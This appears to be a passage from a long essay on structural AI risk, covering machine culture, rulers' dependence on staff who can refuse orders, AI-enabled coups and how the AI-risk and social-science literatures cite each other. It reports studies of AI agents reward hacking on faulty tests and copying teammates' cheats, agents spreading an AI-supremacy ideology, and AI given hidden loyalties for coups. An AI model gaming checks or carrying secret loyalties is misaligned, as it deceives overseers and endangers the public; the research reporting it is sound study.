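*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) studied this process in the laboratory. It compared 15 all-human populations with 15 whose first generation included three machines among its eight members. The machines practised on 1,000 puzzles in the time humans took to practise on six. Later generations learned from earlier ones without knowing which demonstrators were machines, and some of the machines' discoveries survived after the machines had gone. The study warns that people may be unable to preserve other machine discoveries, which would leave them reliant on machines.

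Influence on everyday speech is harder to measure, because people may be reading out what a chatbot wrote. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore used 737,083 hours of conversation from podcasts that seemed unscripted, and compared words that ChatGPT favours with other words that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

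"Delve" then fell to 15% below its expected level, at about the time the public began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people won't develop "cultural antibodies" to AI quickly enough, though in this small case people did. But a new ChatGPT model became free at about the same time, so public awareness may not be the whole explanation. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common, perhaps because fewer people had learned to associate them with chatbots.

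*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also examined unscripted speech and found a moderate, selective shift towards words that AI overuses, but no significant rise in "delve". It had no comparison like Yakura and colleagues', so it couldn't firmly attribute the shift to AI.

An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives better causal evidence. They had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

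Opinions can shift in a similar way to the harmless preference for "mug". *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The assistant favoured one side, and the views people expressed afterwards moved towards it.

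Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments. The researchers think this is because people had in effect written the biased views themselves. This is a problem for the reply from audience research, because Hall's viewers could reject a message when they recognised it as someone else's, which is much harder with a sentence you have just typed. However, the experiments measured attitudes soon after the task, so the shift may not last.

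In all these studies, AI passes something on to people, as the second stage requires, but none of them tests whether this could make a harmful idea last.

### Music that hardly anyone plays

The streaming service Deezer uses software to detect music that is entirely AI-generated. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) give figures for a little over a year:

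| | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | Over 28% | – |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | About 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

At three minutes each, one day's AI tracks would take about six months to play. Simon's point applies here, since the supply of music has grown sharply and listeners have no more hours in the day.

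Genuine demand is even lower than the figures in the last column. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually because automated accounts played the tracks to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. The fraudulent streams look rather like the fourth stage, because machines are playing machine-made music that no person hears, but a human fraudster is behind them and stops earning when Deezer detects the fraud and withholds the royalties.

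Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so low demand there doesn't prove that people dislike AI music. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by Deezer (2026) and the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. The two groups were different people, and one track is not much, but many listeners evidently don't know when they are playing AI music.

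When asked, 41% of streaming users said they wanted to filter out AI music. The company already excludes it from recommendations, so at present a human decision about what to promote strongly affects what spreads. A service that earned more from AI tracks might choose to recommend them.

### Habits that spread between machines

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence of transmission without people. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 AI agents, using programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected, so an agent that did this was cheating, while an honest agent would fail the test or report it.

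When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, labelled to show whether the check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the record as permission to cheat, or may just learn from it a method that works.

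Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to find out how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

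Cheating spread among these agents by imitation, much as a human custom would, but it didn't last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. In a separate experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. The habit mostly failed to outlive the agents' memories, as it would have to do to count as a culture.

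Most of the experiments also used a single model and a cheat that Vaid had planted. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Undesired behaviour also seems to have spread among agents in recent incidents outside the laboratory. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that it is unclear how strong this effect is, because those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

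Kulveit and colleagues give a longer-lasting example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies. But people did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney interesting.

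In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can pass beliefs and goals to one another through ordinary messages, sometimes over many steps. The content often drifted towards what the models found more acceptable. The anthropologist Dan Sperber had described a similar process in people, who reshape ideas as they pass them on, so that different versions converge on what he called "attractors". *Technohybridism* (2026) places his theory and machine culture in the same field. If AI systems have their own attractors, the culture they carry would drift towards what suits them, as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

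The drift is fairly benign for now. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, a brief warning made agents almost immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". But this protection differs from the host limit, which makes an idea that destroys its human believers fail whatever anyone intends. Harmful ideas fail among AI agents probably because companies trained the agents to reject them. In the same study, some models adopted an ideology of AI supremacy that others refused.

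## The assumption that institutions are staffed by humans

An idea used to die out if it killed everyone who believed it. Governments have had a similar limit, because they need people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. This protects the population because soldiers and police can refuse orders, and because a government has to be careful about harming the families and neighbourhoods they come from.

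This suggests the strongest case for thinking that structural AI risk research adds something new:

1. Theories of taxation, oil states and lobbying all assume, usually without saying so, that people run the institutions they describe.
2. Those people can refuse orders, leak documents, strike or desert.
3. Their ability to do so limits how far any institution can turn against the population.
4. AI could remove the limit by doing their work.
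5. So we can't simply extend findings about institutions run by people to institutions run by machines.

Every step is open to objection, including the claim that earlier writers overlooked the assumption.

### Older accounts of obedience

In the middle of the sixteenth century, the French writer La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why so many people obey one man. He wrote that a tyrant has only the eyes and hands that his subjects lend him. Guards alone can't keep a tyrant in power, he argued, because Roman emperors were more often killed by their own archers than saved by them. A tyrant depends on a handful of men who profit from his rule, the hundreds who profit under them, and the thousands below those. If people stop serving him, he falls without a fight. La Boétie had no reason to consider cameras that can monitor a crowd by themselves, which would let a tyrant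 watch his subjects without needing other subjects to do the watching.

David Hume came closer in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He thought that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed are so numerous that force is always on their side. An emperor of Rome might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". On this account, a ruler's dependence on his guards limits his power. If he replaced them with machines, he would need nobody's good opinion. Hume didn't draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from his argument.

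In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the political scientist Gene Sharp turned the same idea into practical advice, listing 198 methods of protest and non-cooperation. He argued that a ruler's power comes from authority, people who obey, their skills, their habits and beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. All of these depend on cooperation, so people can withdraw them. AI could supply the labour, the skills and the punishment, but it couldn't as easily supply authority, the belief that the ruler has a right to be obeyed. However, a ruler who had everything else might not need authority.

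Sharp was mainly interested in open resistance. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about quieter kinds of discretion. Teachers, police officers and welfare staff have too many cases, and rules that don't quite fit those cases, so in practice their decisions become the policy. A benefits clerk may overlook a late form, for example. But Lipsky also described less kind uses of discretion, such as officials rationing their help and favouring the clients most likely to succeed.

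Lipsky argued that this discretion would last because the work called for human judgement, which nobody could program and machines could not replace. So at least one classic text openly states the assumption and the condition under which it would fail.

Other scholars noticed when this assumption began to fail. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how Dutch agencies had automated student grants and traffic fines. They argued that discretion had passed from the officials who dealt with the public to the people who designed the systems. The claim that all earlier theories assumed human staff is therefore false, though true of most of the theories of taxation and lobbying that Kulveit and colleagues draw on.

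### Arendt's robot soldiers

One precedent is the distinction the political philosopher Hannah Arendt drew between power and violence in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay she expanded into the book *On Violence* the following year. In her account, power is people's ability to act together, so it always requires many people, whereas violence relies on tools and can, up to a point, be carried out without many people.

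Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, so Arendt thought that a revolution's chances depended on whether the army and police still obeyed, and hardly at all on improvements in weapons. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, weapons changed hands within hours once the army and police stopped obeying. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals because he couldn't rely on orders alone, and in Arendt's view he won their support with concessions.

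Hannah Arendt wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a button destroy anyone he pleased. She took the possibility seriously, having cited earlier in the essay a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years.

Arendt's remark is much more than what Merton calls an adumbration, a vague hint. She explains why rulers need supporters, what would end that need, and what a ruler could do afterwards. Her remark also passes the test of whether someone who had only the old book would have drawn the new conclusion, because one reader did. Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), applied the passage to drones and warned that they threatened to end even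 the loneliest tyrant's dependence on other people. His *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022) then applied it to AI and authoritarian governments, three years before *Gradual Disempowerment*.

But the remark covers only soldiers and police. Arendt doesn't extend it to clerks, judges or taxpayers, and her man with the button is still in charge. Elsewhere in the essay she calls bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", and thinks it would be the worst tyranny because no one is left to answer for what it does. Arendt didn't connect the two passages, but together they describe a state that needs no supporters and answers to no one, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' worst case.

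She also argued that violence can destroy power but never create it. In her account, Stalin's officials relaxed the terror after his death largely because they realised that more of it would paralyse the country. A ruler with robot soldiers would still have this problem, because frightened people run hospitals and railways badly. The problem would disappear if machines ran those services too.

Arendt therefore anticipates gradual disempowerment in Merton's sense, because she had part of the idea but not all its implications. Kulveit and colleagues rediscovered her narrower point about soldiers and police. They add the claim that machines could replace people's cooperation as well as their force.

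### How often people refuse

An institution's human staff protect the public only if they sometimes refuse orders, and the record is not encouraging. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion ordered his men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older policemen who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of the roughly 500 men stepped forward at once.

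A refusal may also change nothing. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and his troops advanced into the city under other officers and were among those who fired on civilians. Leaders can usually replace one general, so refusal limits them only when many people refuse together or when the leaders fear that many would.

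Research on uprisings provides evidence on mass refusal. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a defection only when the security forces' execution of orders broke down on a large scale, not when individuals deserted.

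Among campaigns that faced violent repression, defections more than quadrupled the chances of success. In this kind of model, such figures usually refer to odds. If so, defections would raise a one-in-five chance of success to about one in two.

Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Nearly half of the nonviolent successes therefore came without a defection, but this may overstate how many routes to success machine soldiers would leave open. Other people's refusal may explain some of these successes. Stephan and Chenoweth mention the European revolutions of 1989. In many of these, officials or civilians abandoned the government although the security forces did not, and AI could replace officials as well. A ruler may also give way because he expects his soldiers to refuse, in which case no defection appears in the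 data.

The fourfold figure probably exaggerates the effect of defection, because soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is already losing. The data record each campaign only at its peak, so we can't easily tell whether soldiers defected before or after the ruler began to lose.

The same data are now the subject of a wider dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011), the book-length version of the study. They found that the book had misreported some results, and that the advantage of nonviolent over violent campaigns did not survive modest changes to the statistical models. Chenoweth and Stephan have posted corrected tables. In their August 2026 reply, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, they call the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about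 whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones and doesn't directly concern the effect of defection, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one estimate from these data.

People can also disobey without deserting. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated the forms of disloyalty and found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support. Desertion and switching sides were more likely in violent campaigns. This may explain why Stephan and Chenoweth, who combined these forms, found that nonviolent methods had no significant effect on defection. An AI that carried out every order at full effort would remove the option of shirking, which is the safest way for a frightened policeman to disobey.

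### The limit before full automation

A government doesn't have to replace all its staff to weaken the limit that their refusal places on it. Suppose a ruler has 30,000 police and needs 10,000 of them to clear the streets. He fails only if more than 20,000, or two thirds of the force, refuse. If machines do nine tenths of the work, he needs only 1,000 police and fails only if more than 29,000, or 97%, refuse. He can also pick the most loyal 1,000.

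However, the people who remain may be harder to replace. A thousand technicians could have more leverage than a thousand constables, since one technician might disable many machines at once. In 2011 the US Air Force needed about 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and many people could therefore refuse. Berkowitz considers this objection in the Hannah Arendt Center essay and accepts that no tyrant is fully independent. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves much more easily than someone who has to arrest or kill dissenters. That seems right, since an engineer who updates a drone's navigation system may never learn what the drone was used for.

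### Two states with the same income

Rentier theory explains how a government with outside income can stop depending on taxpayers. The effect of the income can be separated from the effect of the police by comparing two hypothetical countries that have the same income but different police, and are otherwise as similar as possible. One sells oil and the other runs data centres. Each government receives 50 billion a year without taxing anyone, spends 20 billion of it on schools, clinics and subsidies, and leaves its ruler the other 30 billion. The oil state has 50,000 human police. The AI state instead has machines that cost the same and always obey.

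Both rulers consider abolishing the services and keeping the whole 50 billion. If they do, people will protest, and a ruler whose police refuse to disperse the protesters will lose everything. Suppose ordinary police would refuse half the time, but that a bonus of 100,000 each, or 5 billion in total, would reduce this to one time in ten:

| Police | Chance that they refuse | Ruler expects if he keeps the services | Ruler expects if he abolishes them |
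|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 30 billion | 25 billion |
| Human, with the bonus | 10% | 30 billion | 40.5 billion |
| Machine | 0% | 30 billion | 50 billion |

The ruler keeps the services when he has ordinary human police, and would do so as long as the chance of refusal was above 40%. He abolishes the services when he has machines instead. If the two countries swapped police, they would swap policies too, so it makes no difference whether the money comes from oil or AI.

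Human police may give everyone else little protection, because a ruler who can buy their loyalty with a small bonus will abandon the public anyway. Rentier theory already includes this case. The police themselves do much better when the force is human, because they get the bonus and can demand more next year. With machines, the ruler doesn't have to pay anyone outside the household.

Many economic models treat repression as something a ruler buys at a price. An economist could represent machine police in these models by setting a lower price, but that would miss the fact that soldiers have interests of their own. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), by Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, includes those interests. In its model, elites need an army to hold down the population and then have to stop the army from seizing power for itself. Perfectly obedient machines would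 solve the elites' problem. The case of machine police is therefore an application of a model like this one, with no new premise needed, but an extension of theories that never mention the soldiers' choices.

The objection to extending older findings is stronger when it concerns evidence. Ross's study of oil and democracy covered 113 countries that differed in income, religion and much else, but all had human police. Statistical analysis can't estimate the effect of something that never varies, and more data on oil states would not help because the police would still all be human.

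Even so, existing security forces provide some evidence. They have differed in how closely they are tied to the population, and those differences may at least indicate the direction of the effect. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, identified ten factors that make troops more or less likely to defect. In 2011 Egypt's army, which relied on conscripts from across the country, declined to save President Mubarak. Bahrain's forces, which had recruited many Sunni Muslims from abroad to police a mostly Shia population, stayed loyal to the king. Two countries prove little, but comparing many such forces would be a sensible way to start testing the human-staffing argument before automated forces exist to study.

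### Coups without supporters

Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups makes the most use of this argument. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could let someone seize power without human supporters. Heads of state could openly insist on military and government systems that obey them personally. Someone inside an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, which would spread with every copy of the system. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

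The risk of leaks has helped protect governments from coups, and AI systems with secret loyalties could weaken that protection. A plotter in an ordinary coup has to recruit officers, and any of them may inform on him. If each recruit has a 5% chance of informing, a plot with 20 recruits stays secret 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and a plot with 100 recruits less than 1% of the time. A plotter who gave an AI system a secret loyalty might need to hide only one change, even if the system ran on thousands of machines.

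Refusal has also stopped coups in progress. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to take part in the assault, which machines controlled by the plotters would have carried out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

But machines could also be loyal to the constitution. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree that AI systems must not help anyone stage a coup, and to audit the systems for hidden loyalties. AI soldiers that reliably refused illegal orders could protect the public better than the policemen at Józefów did. This is the most important objection to the claim that AI removes the limit, because it makes the loss of refusal a design choice rather than a consequence of the technology. However, whoever controls the training makes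 that choice, and the buyers may be the people with the most reason to want obedient systems. A ruler could also have a system retrained if it refused, which is harder to do with a regiment.

A reader of the study also argued, in an online comment, that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily get help controlling it from the people he has pushed aside. This would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power. Medieval sultans of Egypt had a comparable problem. They bought slave soldiers from abroad, the Mamluks, partly because men without local ties seemed more dependable. In 1250 the Mamluks murdered the sultan, and they went on to rule Egypt for more than two and a half centuries.

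So an institution without human staff might serve one person, the law or nobody. The human-staffing argument shows that a protection would disappear, but not who would benefit. That depends again on whether AI systems do what their owners want.

### How much governments had automated by late 2026

At the end of 2026, no government was close to running without people. The United States alone had well over a million people on active military duty. Automation had gone furthest in particular tasks, and its effect on the ability of staff to refuse orders depended on which tasks were automated.

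The war in Ukraine has produced the closest thing to Arendt's robot soldiers. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, and in July 2025 another brigade said it had taken prisoners in the same way. The remote operators of these machines were much safer than infantry would have been, but they could still have refused orders, so replacing soldiers at the front does not by itself remove the human decision.

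Software has gone further in offices. Around 2016 Australia automated a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Staff had previously checked mismatches between people's tax records and the income they reported. The new system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, treated any difference as a probable debt and left the recipient to disprove it. Someone who had worked for six months and then honestly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have been overpaid. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

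This needed only simple arithmetic, not AI. Some staff objected, including a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, but the letters no longer depended on their judgement. The government conceded in court in 2019 that one such debt had no legal basis, and later repaid hundreds of thousands of people. Taylor and her colleagues had lost most of their ability to stop a bad decision, though they kept their jobs. Judges, journalists and lawyers outside the agency still had that ability.

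Governments also have respectable reasons to want officials who can't use their own judgement. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. Kulveit and colleagues list the same attraction among the pressures on states to adopt AI, since software that its owners can control would not take bribes or build its own power base. They add that it would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. Replacing officials with such software to prevent corruption would therefore also remove people who might refuse to sign a contract they think is wrong.

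## How far the two literatures cite and use each other

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, cites some work on economics and politics but leaves out many relevant writers. For example, it doesn't cite Hume, Arendt or Sharp, who all explained why rulers depend on people who can refuse orders.

### Seventy references

The list has 70 entries. Some could go under more than one heading, but a reasonable sorting looks like this:

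| Field | References |
|---|---|
| AI, AI policy and existential risk | 31 |
| Political science, public administration and sociology | 14 |
| Culture, media and cultural evolution | 12 |
| Economics and business | 10 |
| Law and the professions | 3 |

Robin Hanson's three entries are in the first row because of their subject. Anyone who would rather count him as an economist can move them to the fourth.

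About a third of the works Kulveit and colleagues cite, 24 in all, come from economics or the study of politics and society. These include works by Tilly, Levi, Beblawi and Luciani, Lipsky, Kaldor, and Korinek and Stiglitz, so it is wrong to say that they ignore these fields altogether. But they cite no principal-agent theory, no public choice, nothing by Marx or the Frankfurt School, and none of the critics of the resource curse thesis. They also cite nothing by Daron Acemoglu, whose models of automation (with Restrepo) and of democracy (with Robinson) are closer to their argument than most of the works they cite.

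Leaving out the Frankfurt School matters little, because the argument about culture comes from evolutionary theory. The omission of principal-agent theory is odd, since Christiano mentions it in the cited essay and Hanson had argued with him about it. Leaving out the literature on the resource curse probably does the most harm, because a reader who knew of Haber and Menaldo's challenge would have less confidence in the example of oil states.

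### How much the citations do

The paper explains an argument or result from only seven of the 24 works it cites: Korinek and Stiglitz, Korinek and Suh, Kaldor, Tilly, Beblawi and Luciani, Dafoe, and MacInnes and colleagues. Three others supply statistics, and the remaining 14 appear only in brackets after a general statement. For example, the paper cites Levi's book for half a sentence about voluntary compliance but doesn't use her account of when taxpayers comply.

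Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz's paper five times. They cite Korinek and Suh's once, in the caption of the figure showing wages collapsing. Korinek and Suh's is the only formal economic model they use, and they write no equations of their own.

Some of the paper's bracketed citations fit badly. It cites *The Myth of the Ethical Consumer* to support the claim that people steer the economy by buying in line with their values, but the book argues that people do this much less than they tell pollsters. It cites Paglayan to support the claim that states provided schools because they depended on their citizens, but she found that rulers often built schools to make people obedient. It also misses an opportunity by citing Lipsky's book to show that officials exercise discretion, but not for his claim that machines couldn't replace that discretion, which is the assumption the paper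 is meant to challenge.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that scenarios of this kind draw on the social sciences "only superficially". The 14 bracketed citations partly support his complaint. He also calls the scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that technology drives social change and people mostly react, and he cites a 2015 article by Dafoe for a definition. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the same article, so they had already met this objection and taken a side. They take from the article the idea that economic and military competition limits what societies can choose, even if everyone is free to ignore the competition for a while.

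His stronger point is that every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes matters worse. He says they leave out sociologists of conflict, such as Ralf Dahrendorf, who would expect people to organise against a change that hurts them. Kulveit and colleagues do mention protest, but mainly as something AI would help states suppress.

"Gradual Disempowerment" presents its argument as a synthesis. Its conclusion describes the paper as "generalizing the argument from previous work" on single systems, and names Korinek and Stiglitz on the economy and Brinkmann and colleagues on culture. The paper also says that any solution will probably need economics, political science, sociology and anthropology, among other fields.

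Drago and Laine sought more outside help, and they thank five people for reviewing parts of their work on economics and political economy. Most of the links in their chapter on jobs lead to AI companies, benchmarks and news reports. For wages, they rely on Korinek and Suh and on an essay by Matthew Barnett for the research group Epoch AI. Barnett gives three reasons wages might fall: capital could become scarce relative to labour, owners of land and other fixed resources could take a growing share of income, and machines could work for less than people need to live on.

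Drago and Laine write that in Korinek and Suh's modelling, "by default, wages plummet". That overstates the result, since wages rise forever in one of the four scenarios and Korinek and Suh don't treat any of them as the default. Drago and Laine do better on oil states. Their reply to Eibl and Hertog's awkward comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea is a more serious use of political science than most of the citations in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

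### A request for social science

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, joint first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, posted a list of research for other people to do, much of it social science. He complained that existing models take property rights as given. He suggested picking something societies rely on, such as property, currency or legal rights, and asking when it had become unstable in the past and whether a formal model could treat it as changeable. He wanted studies of how power moved after the printing press and other technologies, and wished he had time to read a few books on each. He wanted ways to measure how much influence people are losing, and a formal explanation of why the United States Constitution had not led to centralised power.

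Some of this already existed. Skaperdas published a model of conflict without property rights in 1992. In 1997 the political scientist Barry Weingast formally modeled how constitutions restrain rulers. In his model, citizens can stop a ruler who oversteps only if enough of them act together, and they will do that only if they agree on what counts as overstepping, which a constitution can define for them.

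Douglas half expected this, writing that he wouldn't be surprised if "most of the pieces are out there" for the formal theory he had in mind. He thought a bright undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised comments on the first ten one-page plans sent to him. According to a later note on the post, he had received seven.

Duvenaud also helped to organise workshops on society after AGI. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists 13 talks from July 2025. Among the speakers, MacInnes came from a political science department and Kirthana Singh Khurana from a law school, but none came from an economics department. Khurana argued that making corporations serve the public resembles the problem of aligning AI. An audience member then suggested studying how corporations depart from their shareholders' interests and what people have tried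 to do about it. Berle and Means, and later the principal-agent theorists, had already studied both questions. The audience member may have meant that AI researchers should read that work.

The organisers regretted not pressing the speakers for more precise hypotheses. They then planned a second workshop for December 2025, on culture, economics and governance. The only academic economist in the early line-up of 12 was Anton Korinek, whom they marked as tentative.

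By the third workshop, in May 2026, political economy was the first theme. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* includes questions about how political systems could adapt once they no longer need humans, and whether any stable outcome would preserve values that don't help anyone compete. The ten announced speakers included Samuel Hammond, a think-tank economist, on statecraft and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, on its implications for alignment. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, was to speak on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale". Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many harms through private deals if bargaining takes little time and money, and AI assistants might make such deals practical for millions of people. The workshops thus took up economics and politics faster than they attracted academic economists and political scientists.

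### An economist reaches the same place

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) develops much of the argument from within economics. Jean-Paul Carvalho, who teaches at Oxford, dated his first version 29 January 2025, a day after Kulveit and colleagues submitted theirs. He thanks students for feedback on his early thoughts in 2018 and 2020. Neither side can have copied the other, so this is another multiple discovery.

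Carvalho starts from what he calls the mutual dependency between financial capital, skilled people and labour. Elites supported public schools, health care and pensions partly because they needed workers and feared unrest. If AI and robots do the work, elites lose that reason and have no incentive to pay for a universal income either. The dependency he describes is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. Carvalho thinks elites would lose these incentives whether a few companies controlled AI or anybody could run it cheaply.

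| | Kulveit and colleagues | Carvalho |
|---|---|---|
| What protects people now | Institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation | Social classes need one another |
| Who gains | Possibly no human group | A small human elite |
| What happens to output | It may boom | It may shrink |
| What happens to skills | People stop training for jobs that AI may take | The same, and the loss spreads from person to person |
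| Remedies | Measure lost influence, limit AI's role, strengthen democracy | Stronger competition policy, some legislators chosen by lot, national AI systems outside the US |

Carvalho expects output to shrink because the rich could stop using markets. For example, a family that owns a car factory now sells cars, spends the profits on food and staff, and pays tax at several points along the way. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make household machines that grow food and cotton on the family's own land. The family would then buy and sell nothing, so the government would have little to tax and there would be little to count in GDP. This is almost the reverse of a rentier state, because the rich don't need the market or the government's services, and the government has no money.

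He also develops an idea that Kulveit and colleagues cover in a paragraph, that AI could match human ability partly because human ability had fallen. One AI programming system beat about half the entrants in coding competitions, and a later version beat 85%. A school student who reads this may decide not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the system might beat 95% of the next cohort without getting any better. People also pick up skills and working habits from those around them, so the decline can spread.

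Carvalho cites better evidence than Kulveit and colleagues on one important point, whether AI can help governments prevent unrest. Kulveit and colleagues cite a book on digital repression for their forecast that it could. Carvalho cites economists who had already measured the effect. In an article in a leading economics journal, Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced unrest.

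Carvalho's paper also omits relevant work. He cites Acemoglu and Robinson, Stigler, Marx and Skaperdas, all missing from *Gradual Disempowerment*, but not Tilly or Levi. He discusses AI safety as a matter of machines escaping control and writes that analysts have paid relatively little attention to the political and economic problem, but he doesn't cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Christiano, or Critch and Russell, who had all written about it. More surprisingly, he doesn't cite his fellow economists Korinek and Stiglitz either. Missing citations are as much evidence that Carvalho was ignorant of structural AI risk research as that AI researchers were ignorant of economics.

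The two papers have only two references in common, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a business book on AI called *Prediction Machines*.

Carvalho's paper is strong evidence for part of the repackaging charge. He had read some writers on advanced AI, but he reached most of the conclusions of structural AI risk research using his own field's reasoning about institutions. He doesn't argue that the elite could lose control of its machines, since he describes the danger as "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI", and he doesn't discuss a culture that machines carry on among themselves. He also considered his analysis unusual for an economist. He contrasts it with *Power and Progress* (2023), in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages but not create mass joblessness. Economists had the theory, but some of the most prominent hadn't accepted the premise about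 what AI could do.

### Who has taken up the thesis

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closest to combining the two literatures. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Both are economists, and they cite Korinek and Stiglitz as well as Critch and Russell's production web. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect lower costs and competition to make people hand decisions to AI. They add that keeping slow human decision-makers involved would hold back growth, so they doubt it could last.

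They then ask how much a planner who cared about human welfare would pay to reduce the risk of disaster. The answer depends mostly on whether wealth can keep adding to people's satisfaction without limit. If it can, a large enough boom outweighs some chance of extinction. With realistic risk aversion it doesn't, and the planner would pay a great deal for safety or might not build such AI at all. They assume the loss of control and calculate its cost, so their model doesn't test whether the loss would happen.

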